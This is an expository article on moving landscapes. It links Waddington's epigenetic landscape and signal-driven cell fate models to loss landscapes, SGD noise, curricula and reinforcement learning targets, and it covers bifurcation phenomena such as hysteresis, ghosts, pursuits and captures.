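# Moving landscapes in development, curricula, reinforcement learning and continual learning

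## What is a landscape, and what does it mean for one to move?

In developmental biology and machine learning, a landscape is a picture of change as downhill motion. A point on a surface represents the current state of a system, such as a cell in an embryo or a neural network in training, and the slope at that point determines where the system goes next. Biologists use the picture to explain how cells with the same genes become neurons or kidney cells. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain how a network arrives at one set of parameters out of many possible ones. Most drawings show a fixed surface, but in an embryo and in several common kinds of training, the surface changes shape as the point moves, so its shape at any one moment is not enough to predict where the point will end up.

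### Waddington's ball

The biological version comes from the embryologist Conrad Hal Waddington. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Epigenetic Landscape*, its first illustration was John Piper's sketch of a river flowing down into a delta, in *Organisers and Genes*. The famous drawing is in Waddington's 1957 book *The Strategy of the Genes*. It shows a ball at the top of a slope that divides into branching valleys. The ball is a developing cell, each valley is a route the cell can take as it matures, and each fork is a point where it takes one route or the other. The valley walls explain why development is reliable. If a disturbance knocks the ball partway up a wall, the slope returns it to the valley floor, further along the same route. Waddington called this canalisation.

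A second figure in the same book shows the underside of the surface, with ropes running down to pegs. Verd, Crombach and Jaeger (2014), in *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model*, treat this as crucial to the idea. As the genetic or environmental context changes, the ropes pull and stretch the surface, which changes the routes open to the cell. The upper drawing is better known, though, and Vittadello, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell fate dynamics*, object that it makes development look like a ball on pre-existing geology, whatever Waddington intended.

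Modern models replace the drawing with a function. *Quantifying cell transitions in C. elegans with data-fitted landscape models* describes the state of a cell by a position $x$ and the height of the surface by a potential $V(x)$. The cell moves downhill until it reaches a low point, an attractor, which represents a stable fate. $V$ also depends on parameters that signals from the cell's surroundings control, and these shape the surface as the ropes do in the drawing. Only a restricted class of systems has an exact potential. For the rest, as Verd and colleagues explain, modellers compute an approximation from the system's motion. With a neural network, by contrast, somebody writes down the surface first and then makes the network descend it.

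### The loss landscape

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, written together as $w$. Training needs examples, each with a target (the answer the network should give), and a loss, which is a number that grows as predictions get further from targets. Training usually aims to minimise the average loss over the training examples (Dive into Deep Learning, *Stochastic Gradient Descent*). The loss landscape is that average as a function of $w$, for one fixed distribution of data and one fixed set of targets. Nobody can draw it for a real network. Even the small language model trained in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has about 3 million parameters, so its landscape is a surface over a space of about 3 million dimensions.

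A very small case shows most of what matters. Suppose a "network" has one parameter and outputs $w$ whatever the input, and suppose the training data contain four targets: 1, 2, 3 and 6. With half the squared error as the loss, the landscape is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2 + 1.75,$$

a bowl whose bottom is at 3, the mean of the targets. The loss there is not zero, because no single number fits all four.

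Gradient descent is the standard way down. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the slope of the surface at the learner's position, and each step goes against it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla L(w).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In the bowl above, the gradient is $w-3$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a start at 0, the parameter moves to 0.3, then to 0.57, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the minimum at 3. A larger rate closes the gap faster, up to a point. When $\alpha$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the parameter diverges.

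Real surfaces have more features than a bowl. *Fitting models*, a chapter of Prince's deep-learning textbook, fits a wave-shaped curve with two parameters to 28 data points and plots the resulting loss surface. This surface has several minima, points where the gradient is zero and the loss rises in every direction, but only one is the lowest. It also has saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the surface rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass.

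What separates a minimum from a saddle is curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. For many parameters the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, written $\nabla^2 L$. McAllester (2017), in *An SGD Progress Theorem*, uses it in the standard approximation for a small move $\Delta$:

$$L(w+\Delta) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w)^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}\nabla^2 L(w)\,\Delta.$$

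At a point with zero gradient, only the last term determines whether the loss rises or falls. If it is positive for every direction of $\Delta$, the point is a minimum, and if its sign varies with the direction, the point is a saddle. Directions in which it is zero are common in neural networks, and the Hessian doesn't determine how the loss changes along them. A loss that grows with the fourth power of the distance and a loss that does not grow at all both have zero second derivative at the point, which is one reason Hoogland and colleagues measure flatness by other means.

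A basin is the set of starting points from which descent on a frozen surface ends at the same minimum. Neighbouring basins meet along a boundary, the ridge between two valleys, and the lowest point of that ridge is a saddle. In the textbook's example, two starts inside the right valley lead to the lowest minimum and a third start, outside it, leads to a worse one. The starting point settles the matter. (Strictly this holds for very small steps. A learner with a large learning rate can jump a ridge in one stride.)

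### Why batch noise is not movement

Supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, has a single fixed surface in its textbook form. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) states the goal as low expected loss on pairs of inputs and outcomes from one fixed distribution. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) contrasts its own targets with those of supervised learning, which are fixed before learning begins. Neither the data nor the targets depend on the network's current weights or how long it has been training, so the whole surface exists before the first step. A second network that starts from different weights descends the same surface.

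If a moving landscape meant only that successive steps use different loss surfaces, nearly all modern training would qualify. Almost nobody computes the gradient over all the data at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch instead, and each batch has its own loss surface. *Fitting models* notes that SGD can be read as "deterministic gradient descent on a constantly changing loss function".

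The answer, from the same passage, is that the expected loss and the expected gradient at any point stay the same. In the example with four targets, a batch of one gives a bowl with its bottom at 1, 2, 3 or 6. The gradients on these bowls are $w-1$, $w-2$, $w-3$ and $w-6$, and their average is $w-3$ at every value of $w$ throughout training. The average surface therefore stays fixed even though the surfaces change from batch to batch. A practical test for movement is to hold the parameters fixed, average the gradient over many batches, and repeat the measurement later. The two averages agree to within sampling error if batch noise is the only source of change, and differ by more than that if the landscape has moved in a way that matters at that point.

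Noise still affects the learner. A step can go downhill on the surface of its batch and uphill on the full surface, which is how SGD sometimes escapes from one valley into another. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) recounts a view from physics that treats SGD as random motion, with the loss as energy and the batch noise as temperature. In this view, more noise lets the learner cross ridges that would otherwise trap it, but the ridges don't move. The average path of a noisy learner can also differ from the path of a noiseless one, because on an uneven surface the average slope over scattered positions can differ from the slope at their average position.

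Noise can even make a loss curve look as if the landscape had changed. Practitioners commonly cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at set points in training, and course slides from the University of Toronto attribute the large, sudden drops in loss that follow to a reduction in gradient noise. Before the cut, noise kept the learner bouncing above the valley floor, and afterwards it settles closer to the floor. The learning rate does not appear in $L(w)$, so a learning rate schedule changes how the learner moves without changing the landscape.

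### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Two of the ways a landscape can move are easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error without being given correct answers. Mnih and colleagues trained networks to play Atari video games from screen images, and their set-up illustrates the standard terms.

The state is the situation the agent faces. In the Atari work, it is a record of what has appeared on the screen. The network receives the last four frames of this record, because a single frame leaves out too much. An action is one of the agent's possible moves, of which there are between 4 and 18, depending on the game. The policy is the rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that in these games reflects the change in score.

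The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. The value function $v(s)$ gives the expected return from state $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$. Value depends on the policy as well as the game, since the same position is worth more to a player who plays it well.

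### Four causes of movement

A snapshot landscape is the ordinary surface, with minima, saddles and basins, that we get by freezing the data and the targets at one moment of training. A moving landscape is a sequence of snapshots that differ from one another. We use two notations, one for when the learner moves the surface and one for when something else does.

The first is $L(w; s(t))$, where $s$ is whatever sets the shape of the surface from outside. $s$ changes with time $t$ regardless of what the learner does. External signals to a cell fit the same form, with $x$ in place of $w$.

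A curriculum is a plan for changing which examples the learner sees or how much they count. It is the most orderly case of a moving landscape. Suppose a trainer considers the target 6 in the small example difficult, so begins with only 1, 2 and 3, then raises the weight $s$ on the 6 from 0 to 1. The bottom of the bowl is at $(6+6s)/(3+s)$, so it moves from 2 to 3 as $s$ rises. The final surface is the ordinary one, in which all four targets count equally.

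Outside drift has the same notation, but nobody plans it to help the learner. Perdomo and colleagues describe the general problem, usually called concept drift, as learning while the target distribution changes over time. In continual learning, where a network trains on a succession of tasks, the change is often abrupt. For example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and then its training photographs switch to ships and lorries. A trainer can slow down a curriculum that runs too fast, but the pace of outside drift is set elsewhere and the learner has to cope with it.

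The second notation is $H(w,u)$, where $w$ is the position from which the learner takes its next step and $u$ is a second copy of its parameters, usually current or slightly old, that determines the shape of the surface. The learner computes the slope in $w$ while holding $u$ still, takes its step, and sooner or later copies $w$ into $u$. The copying moves the surface. In the small example, suppose that predictions influence what they predict, so that every target rises by half of the prediction in force. Then

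$$H(w,u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w - 3 - \tfrac{u}{2}\right)^2 + 1.75.$$

With $u=0$ the bottom is at 3. When a learner moves there and publishes its new prediction, the bottom moves to 4.5, and when the learner moves to 4.5 and publishes again, the bottom moves to 5.25. These steps converge to 6, where the prediction matches the targets it produces.

The surface can also depend on the learner through the data it trains on. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on outcomes that its last model helped to produce. They write $\mathcal{D}(u)$ for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters $u$, and the surface is the expected loss of $w$ on that distribution. On-policy reinforcement learning has the same structure, because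 the agent trains on data that its current policy generates. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the action with the highest estimated value is to move left, most training samples come from the left side of the screen, and if that action changes to moving right, the samples shift to the right side.

Or the learner can enter through the targets. Temporal-difference learning trains a value function without waiting to observe the full return. It takes the reward of one step, adds the discounted value that the learner's own parameters assign to the next state $s'$, and uses the sum as the target for the present state. Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, write the resulting surface as a function of two sets of parameters. With $d(s)$ for the weight on each state and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over rewards and next states, it is

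$$H(w,u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s d(s)\left(\mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma v(s';u)\right] - v(s;w)\right)^2.$$

Even if the states and rewards in the training data never change, the surface over $w$ changes whenever $u$ does. (Asadi and colleagues put the arguments in the opposite order, target copy first, and so do Perdomo and colleagues in their version for data.)

The two notations differ in what happens when the learner stops updating $w$. Under $L(w;s(t))$, the surface keeps changing for as long as the schedule or drift continues, whereas under $H(w,u)$ it stops changing once $u$ has finished adjusting to $w$, because that adjustment was the only thing changing it.

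Real training runs combine several causes of movement. The Atari agents chose a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million of 10 million frames. This planned schedule changed which situations filled the training data. The agents' own play generated that data, although a memory of the last million frames smoothed the effect of any one change in behaviour. Their targets also came from the network's own estimates. The rules of each game stayed the same, so there was no outside drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against taking too literally the common description of this method as supervised regression. Each update looks like regression on a batch of examples with targets, but over many updates the network changes both the examples and the targets.

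## How do developmental signals reshape a cell's landscape?

Waddington did not mean his surface to be permanently fixed. The pegs under it stand for genes, and the ropes for their effects on development. *A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification* quotes him as writing that genes act "by determining which path shall be followed from a certain point of divergence".

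*Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics* (2016) objects, however, that the drawing doesn't work if taken literally. Two genes are enough to define a two-dimensional surface, so it makes no sense to put thousands more underneath one. Modern models move the genes onto the surface, where a cell's position summarises the activity of many of them. The signals that replace the ropes include WNT and FGF, proteins that cells in an embryo use to influence one another.

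### Signals as parameters

One dimension is enough to show what a signal can do. Let $x$ be the state of a cell, $s$ the strength of a signal, and

$$V(x;s) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - s x.$$

The cell moves downhill with velocity $-\partial V/\partial x = x - x^3 + s$. Without the signal, the landscape has valleys at $-1$ and $1$ and a ridge between them at $0$. At $s = 0.2$, the left valley is at about $-0.88$ and the ridge at about $-0.21$. At $s \approx 0.385$, the left valley and the ridge meet near $-0.58$ and disappear, leaving only the right valley. Lowering the signal below this value recreates the left valley.

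A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of resting states as a parameter varies. This one is a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation, in which a valley floor and a ridge or pass merge.

Suppose a cell is resting at $-1$ when the signal jumps to 0.5, and the signal later stops. If the cell has only reached $-0.3$ by then, the ridge reappears in front of it and it rolls back to $-1$. Verd and colleagues call this capture, meaning that a boundary between basins changes and leaves the cell in a different basin. If the cell has reached 0.2 when the signal stops, it carries on to 1 and stays there. Its fate has changed, even though the surface is the same as it was before the signal.

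### Why a gene network can have a landscape

A gene-network model has one differential equation for each gene product, giving the rate at which that product's level changes. Most such models have no potential in the simple sense. If the levels $x$ and $y$ of two gene products followed the steepest downward slope of some $V(x,y)$, the effect of $y$ on the rate of $x$ would have to equal the effect of $x$ on the rate of $y$, because both would be $-\partial^2 V/\partial x\,\partial y$. Many real networks don't meet this condition. For example, when an activator switches on its own inhibitor, one effect is positive and the other is negative.

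Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, get round the problem by keeping the downhill motion and giving up the steepest slope. They consider systems with finitely many resting states, no cycles or chaos, and no paths that run off to infinity, whose qualitative behaviour survives small changes to the equations. In such a system, draw an arrow from one resting state to another whenever some path leads from the first to the second. Mathematicians had already shown that these arrows never form a loop. It is therefore possible to assign a height to every resting state so that all the arrows point down, and then to extend the heights to a potential that falls along every path. The motion is

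$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\sum_j g^{ij}(x)\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_j},$$

where $g^{ij}$ comes from a metric, a rule for measuring distance that can vary from place to place. It turns and stretches the slope but never points the cell uphill. (The match may also require adjustments to the equations very close to the resting states.)

A cell's route depends on the metric as well as the height of the surface. In *A geometrical perspective on development*, Raju and Siggia (2023) plot two flows with the same potential but different metrics. The resting states are identical, but the paths between them differ greatly. To predict a cell's fate, a modeller also needs the escape routes, which run down from each saddle to the attractors on either side.

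Rand and colleagues extended the older mathematics to cover what happens when signals change the parameters. For at most three attractors and two adjustable parameters, they list every possible arrangement. Two events do most of the work. A fold creates or destroys an attractor, while a heteroclinic flip leaves all the resting states in place and reconnects an escape route to a different attractor. (Rand and colleagues count the flip as a bifurcation too, a "global" one.)

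These theorems are about a class of equations, and whether those equations describe a given tissue is an empirical question. Some developmental systems do oscillate, including the one that divides the vertebrate body into segments. *Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation* (2025) raises a different objection, that noise in gene expression severely limits how widely the landscape picture applies. It recommends working directly with the vector field, the arrows that give the direction and speed of change in each state, whether or not they come from a potential. This approach keeps both the attractors and the dependence on signals.

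### Binary choice and binary flip

Suppose a progenitor cell in state P can become either A or B. *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* (Sáez, Briscoe and Rand, 2022) describes two basic landscapes for this decision.

In the binary choice landscape, the three valleys lie in a line with P in the middle, one pass leading to A and another to B. A signal shrinks the basin of P until its floor merges with one of the passes. If that is the pass to B, every cell in P flows to B, because the other pass is still intact and blocks the way to A. A different signal removes the pass to A instead, and the whole population goes to A. If the signals change in favour of A after a cell has started towards B, the cell has to go back through P to reach A.

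In the binary flip landscape, P is a shallow hollow with a single pass. Beyond the pass, one escape route runs down to either A or B, two valleys with a ridge between them. Cells leave P because a signal destroys it or because noise carries them over the pass. Their fate is determined only after they leave, by which side of the A–B ridge the escape route comes down on. Signals can shift the ridge relative to the route. If the route comes down on A's side, a changing signal can bring the route and the ridge closer together until the route leads straight to the saddle between A and B. Beyond that setting, it leads to B. Near the flip, noise sends some cells each way, so a gradual change in the signal changes the proportions gradually.

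Experiments can test how the valleys are arranged. In the worm *C. elegans*, each cell in a row of precursors takes one of three fates, two of which build the vulva, depending partly on a signal from a nearby anchor cell. Raju and Siggia recount that destroying the anchor cell early leaves every precursor with the non-vulval fate, while destroying it late leaves development normal. At intermediate times, the two vulval fates appear in equal proportions. If the three fates lay in a line, those proportions should vary with the time of destruction. Corson and Siggia therefore modelled the system with a landscape in which each fate connects directly to the other two.

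### Fitting a landscape to stem cells

In *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics*, Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues (2022) built a landscape for mouse embryonic stem cells, which can still become any tissue of the body. Growing the cells in a dish let the team control which signals the cells received and for how long. One drug stopped the cells from secreting their own WNT, so WNT signalling depended on a second drug, CHIR, which activates the pathway. The team supplied FGF directly and could withdraw it or block its effect with an inhibitor.

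By day 2 the cells resemble epiblast, the layer of the early embryo that gives rise to the body. Without CHIR, they become anterior neural cells (precursors of the front of the nervous system) after FGF is gone. CHIR from day 2 turns them into caudal epiblast, a progenitor at the tail end of the embryo. These cells then produce posterior neural cells, which form the spinal cord, and mesoderm, which forms muscle and vertebrae. Longer exposure to CHIR produces a larger share of mesoderm.

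The team measured 23 signalling conditions at seven time points each. They used flow cytometry, which passes cells one at a time through a laser beam and measures chosen proteins by their fluorescence. Five proteins were enough to tell the cell types apart. A clustering algorithm grouped the readings, and the team treated each cell type as an attractor, except for one intermediate type, which they labelled as in transition. They also counted a cell as in transition if its probability of belonging to a cluster was below 0.65. As a check, they examined the correlations between protein levels, which changed smoothly within a cluster and abruptly at its edges, as expected if saddles separate the cell types.

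The proportions over time suggested the shape of the landscape. Epiblast cells all left for anterior neural or all left for caudal epiblast, depending on the signals, which fits a binary choice. Caudal epiblast cells under CHIR left at a roughly constant rate and ended up in a mixture of two fates, which fits a binary flip with noise carrying cells over the pass. The team joined the two landscapes at the caudal epiblast. In the resulting model, 18 parameters set how the signals shape the landscape, one sets the amount of noise, and one governs a memory effect.

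The model includes the memory because removing CHIR on day 4 or day 5 gave nearly the same mixture of fates. In the model, the effect of CHIR outlasts the drug by however long the exposure exceeded 18 hours, so after 36 hours of CHIR the surface keeps its CHIR shape for another 18. Because these cells produce their own FGF, the model also keeps FGF at 90% after the experimenter withdraws it, unless the inhibitor is present. So even in a dish, the drugs present at a given moment don't fully determine the surface.

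To fit the 20 parameters, the team used approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates the model with many parameter settings and keeps those whose output is close to the data. They fitted 343 measured proportions from seven conditions and held back 196 from four others. The fitted model reproduced the held-back data well overall, including an event absent from the fitting data. When CHIR stopped after only 12 hours, many cells that were already leaving the epiblast state returned to it. This happened in both the model and the dish, and it matches the behavior of the cell at $-0.3$ in the one-dimensional example.

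Other predictions failed. The team simulated cells that received 12 hours of CHIR, then two cycles of three hours without it and three hours with it, then CHIR continuously. The model predicted that by day 5 about half the cells would be anterior neural and almost none would be caudal epiblast. The experiment instead produced few anterior neural cells and a substantial caudal epiblast population. The team refitted the model to include these results, which made the caudal epiblast valley more stable.

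They also had to revise the assumption that the signal's effect is proportional to its dose. At half the saturating concentration of CHIR, the prediction for posterior neural cells was off by 40%, and an S-shaped dose curve fitted much better. With that curve, the escape route from caudal epiblast switches from posterior neural to mesoderm at about 1.7 μM of CHIR. Because the team used the pulse and dose data to correct the model, its agreement with those data is not an independent test.

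The better evidence comes from three later tests:

- In the model, no combination of the two signals destroys the anterior neural valley once cells are in it. The team gave anterior neural cells CHIR and FGF on day 4, and they stayed anterior neural.
- The model implied a surface for a condition missing from the fitting data, with no CHIR and with FGF blocked. The caudal epiblast valley should be less stable there, with more cells becoming posterior neural and mesoderm cells staying as they are. The experiments agreed, with a moderate shift after 24 hours of CHIR and a marked one after 36.
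- Retinoic acid, which researchers think blocks FGF signalling in the embryo, gave almost the same proportions as the FGF inhibitor.

The experiments directly measured the proportion of each cell type under each treatment. The surface is inferred from those proportions, assuming that one of the standard arrangements applies. Still, a model that correctly predicts the effect of a combination of signals missing from its fitting data has captured something about how the surface changes, beyond its shape in the conditions already measured. The model also offers an explanation for why cells leave the caudal epiblast slowly. In the model, the valley is shallow and close to disappearing, so cells leave steadily while some progenitors stay in reserve, which suits an embryo that builds its trunk gradually from the tail end.

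The axes of this landscape are abstract, and Sáez and colleagues name a direct link to gene expression as a goal for future work. *Reconstructing Waddington's Landscape from Data*, a preprint by Cislo, Delás and colleagues (2025), fits the landscape in gene-expression space by modelling how the whole distribution of cells moves over time. They applied the method to data from flow cytometry and from RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. For stem cells that imitate the lower part of the developing spinal cord, they recovered a family of landscapes that changes with the level of a morphogen, a signalling molecule whose concentration influences which fate a cell adopts. The valleys matched the known progenitor types. Linear interpolation between landscapes captured the effect of the signal, whereas Sáez and colleagues needed a curve. Applying the landscapes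 one after another reproduced irreversible changes after a temporary exposure to the signal.

### Signals that cells make themselves

An experimenter can set the signals that cells receive in a dish, but in an embryo the signals come largely from other cells, so the shape of the landscape depends on which states the cells have reached.

Raju and Siggia (2024) model a case of this in *A geometrical model of cell fate specification in the mouse blastocyst*. A few days after fertilisation, the inner cell mass, a group of cells inside the mouse embryo, splits into epiblast and primitive endoderm, which forms supporting tissue. High levels of the signal FGF favour primitive endoderm. In the model, FGF comes from cells close to the epiblast state. As more cells become epiblast, the FGF level rises and tilts the landscape towards primitive endoderm for cells that are still undecided.

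Before giving all the cells one shared FGF level, Raju and Siggia checked whether neighbouring cells received similar amounts. They reanalysed another group's live recordings of ERK, a protein that responds to FGF, in 25 embryos. On a scale from $-1$ to 1, the correlation between a cell and its neighbours was only $-0.07$, and a cell gained or lost a neighbour about every 30 minutes. With $x_i$ near 1 for epiblast and near $-1$ for primitive endoderm, they made the cells' contribution to FGF proportional to

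$$\sum_i \max(x_i(t),\,0).$$

This case falls between the two notations $L(w;s(t))$ and $H(w,u)$. Each of the model's 50 cells hardly changes the surface it descends, but together they reshape it as they move. The model also includes a schedule, in which the inner cell mass state loses its stability at a time the modellers set, because nobody knows which signal causes this in the embryo.

Experiments strongly support the feedback itself. Another group mixed normal cells with mutants that cannot become primitive endoderm. About 60% of cells normally take that fate. When normal cells made up less than 60% of the mixture, essentially all the normal cells became primitive endoderm, which compensated for the mutants. Raju and Siggia's model reproduces this pattern, along with published results from embryos moved between media with added FGF and media with an inhibitor.

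The geometry is less certain. Raju and Siggia prefer a binary flip, because in a binary choice landscape both fates are open to the progenitor only at one finely tuned setting of the parameters. They know of no experiment that rules out a binary choice, but they propose one that could, in which cells receive a short pulse of FGF at different times after the progenitor state has lost its stability. In a binary choice landscape, the earliest pulse should change the most fates. In a flip landscape, an early pulse should do little because cells are still in a valley that guides them back on course, and the effect should peak later, when they reach the ridge between the two fates. The shared FGF level is also open to dispute, because another group estimated that the signal reaches only about two neighbours in cultured stem cells.

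Hareesh and Sinha (2026), in *Environmental and cell-cell signaling shape developmental trajectories across morphogenetic landscapes*, consider contact between neighbours instead. They model a row of cells, each with two genes, A and B, that inhibit each other. If $m$ is the difference in their expression, the landscape of a cell is proportional to

$$m^4 - 8\left(\tfrac{1}{4} - K^2\right)m^2 - h\,m.$$

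Here $h$ is a tilt that depends on the cell's position in a morphogen gradient, and a smaller $K$ means stronger inhibition between the genes. Near the middle of the row, where the tilt is small, the landscape has two valleys when $K$ is below ½ and one when $K$ is above ½. If two touching cells have different fates, signalling between them weakens the inhibition and returns both to a single, undifferentiated valley. Touching cells with the same fate don't exchange this signal, so the two valleys remain.

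In simulations without this contact signalling, a reliable boundary between the two tissues required fine tuning near $K = ½$ and took a long time to form. With the signalling, acceptable patterns appeared over a broad range of $K$. This result is theoretical, and the model was not fitted to measured cells.

A cell can also reshape its own surface from within. In Matsushita and Kaneko (2019), in *Homeorhesis in Waddington's Landscape by Epigenetic Feedback Regulation*, the means is epigenetic modification: chemical marks on DNA and its packaging that make a gene easier or harder to express. Each gene has an expression level $x_i$ between $-1$ and 1 and a modification level $\theta_i$, with

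$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F\Big(\sum_j \tfrac{J_{ij}}{\sqrt{N}}\,x_j + \theta_i + c_i\Big) - x_i, \qquad \frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = v\,(a x_i - \theta_i).$$

Here $F$ is a steep switch between off and on, $J_{ij}$ is the effect of gene $j$ on gene $i$, $N$ is the number of genes, and $c_i$ is a constant input. In the second equation, $\theta_i$ drifts towards $a$ times the current expression level, so a gene that is on becomes easier to keep on. The modification level corresponds to $u$ in $H(w,u)$ because it slowly follows the cell's state and changes the forces on that state.

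The rate of copying, $v$, affects which fates cells can reach. In a two-gene example, every cell ends with gene 1 off and gene 2 on when $v$ is below $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$. At these rates, the modifications are more than 10,000 times slower than expression. When $v$ is somewhat larger, some starting points lead to a state with both genes off, and when it is larger still, all of them do.

Larger networks sometimes come close to what Waddington had in mind. In about a fifth of random ten-gene networks, the number of reachable fates both rises and falls as $v$ increases, and most of these networks oscillate before any modifications build up. Groups of cells then leave the shared cycle at successive branch points and settle into separate fates. The proportion of cells reaching each fate hardly depends on where the cells started. The valleys exist only because the modifications change along with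 the cell. If the modifications were held at zero, the cells would cycle indefinitely, which is impossible on a purely downhill surface because height cannot keep falling around a closed loop.

These results all come from simulations. Matsushita and Kaneko note that experiments have shown epigenetic marks change over time, but have not yet established how fast they change or how strongly the changes depend on a gene's own expression.

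## What can happen to a trajectory while the surface changes?

The one-dimensional landscape from the discussion of cell signals also shows why the final surface does not determine the final state. Write the tilt as $h$, since it can stand for a signal, a training schedule or anything else that acts from outside:

$$V(x;h) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - hx.$$

A ball rests where the surface's slope is zero, which is where $x^3 - x = h$. The curve $x^3 - x$ has a local maximum of $2/(3\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.385$ at $x = -1/\sqrt{3} \approx -0.577$ and a local minimum of about $-0.385$ at $x = 1/\sqrt{3}$. A horizontal line at height $h$ therefore crosses it three times when $|h|$ is below 0.385 and once when $|h|$ is above. The surface's curvature, $3x^2 - 1$, is positive at the two outer crossings, which are valleys, and negative at the middle one, which is the ridge. The fold occurs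 at the local maximum, where the left valley meets the ridge.

### A tilt that comes and goes

A ball starts at $-1$ on the level surface, and $h$ rises slowly to 0.5. The ball moves with the left valley until that valley disappears, then rolls to the only remaining valley, at about 1.19. When $h$ is lowered to 0, the left valley reappears, but the ball is on the far side of the ridge and settles at 1. It can return to $-1$ only if $h$ first drops below $-0.385$. This dependence of the state on the direction from which $h$ reached its current value is called hysteresis.

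The ball rolls back to $-1$ if the surface is level again before the ball reaches 0, where the ridge will then be. A stronger tilt leaves less time for this. At $h = 0.5$, the ball takes about 5 units of time to get from $-1$ to 0. At $h = 0.4$, barely past the threshold, it takes about 17 units, because the ground near $-0.577$ is almost flat.

Biologists call this flat remnant of a valley a ghost. Rodríguez-Maroto, Wang and colleagues looked for one in the growing tip of a plant about to flower (*Time-dependent bistability leads to critical slowing down during floral transition in Arabidopsis*, 2026). The level of AP2, a protein that holds back flowering, fell steeply between days 7 and 10, slowly until day 14, and then quickly again. In their simulations, a single moving valley could produce the slowdown but never the second fast drop, which required the first valley to vanish. Close to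 the threshold at which the valley vanishes, the delay scaled as one over the square root of the distance past it.

The same square root limits how long a system can stay past a threshold and still return. For a parameter that changes slowly and then reverses, *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) shows that the maximum distance the parameter can go past the threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the time it spends there. If it goes four times as far, it can stay only half as long. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) confirms this for small overshoots and finds that the permitted time shrinks faster for larger ones.

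Noise makes these limits less exact. In *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points*, Dechert, Gurevich and Heusler (2025) simulated a population of cells in a model with a similar fold. Some cells changed fate before the signal reached the threshold, and in a second run a few changed fate even though the signal never reached it.

### Transitions, pursuits and captures

The tilted ball has one coordinate and one control. Verd and colleagues built their classification on a slightly richer system, a toggle switch in which two genes, X and Y, repress each other and activate themselves. The level $x$ of the first protein follows

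$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x + \frac{x^4}{a^4+x^4}\cdot\frac{b^4}{b^4+y^4} - \lambda_x x,$$

where $\alpha_x$ is activation from outside, $a$ and $b$ are the thresholds for self-activation and for repression by Y, and $\lambda_x$ is the rate of decay. The equation for $y$ has the same form, with thresholds $c$ and $d$. Depending on the parameters, the switch has one, two or three stable states. To follow it while the parameters changed, Verd and colleagues froze them for a short step, computed an approximate surface, moved the system along it, and used the end point as the start of the next step. They found four kinds of behaviour.

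In a *transition*, the system switches from one resting state to another because a bifurcation removes the first. The slow tilt above is an example. In the toggle switch, the system starts at rest with X high and Y low. Then $a$ and $c$ rise together, so each gene needs more of its own protein to stay on. A third valley opens between the other two, with both proteins low, but the system moves into it only when the two outer valleys vanish. By then the system is no longer at rest, because its old valley has moved faster than it could follow.

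In a *pursuit*, the system follows a moving attractor without leaving its basin. When outside activation of both genes rises, the two valleys of the toggle switch move outwards while the boundary between them stays in place. When activation falls, the valleys move inwards, and one of them can pass a system that is still moving outwards. The level of X then rises and falls, although the system stays in the same basin throughout.

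With a second control, a pursuit can even change a cell's fate. If we replace $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ in the ball's landscape with $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, lowering $k$ to $-1$ leaves a single valley at any tilt. Guillemin and Stumpf (2020), in *Non-equilibrium statistical physics, transitory epigenetic landscapes, and cell fate decision dynamics*, describe cell fates with two such controls, an arrangement mathematicians call a cusp. Suppose the ball starts at $-1$ with $k=1$. We tilt the surface left to $h=-0.5$, lower $k$ to $-1$, tilt right to $h=0.5$, raise $k$ back to 1, and level the surface. If we make these changes slowly, the ball ends at 1, carried there by its original valley, which never disappears.

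A *topological capture* happens when a bifurcation creates a new attractor and the boundary of its basin then passes over a system that is still moving towards another attractor. The same rise in $a$ and $c$ produces one if the toggle switch starts away from rest. The system first heads for its original valley, then turns back towards the new one, sometimes long after the bifurcation. Unlike in a transition, the original valley still exists when the system turns. The cell that rolled back from $-0.3$ when its signal stopped is an example in which the capture happened quickly.

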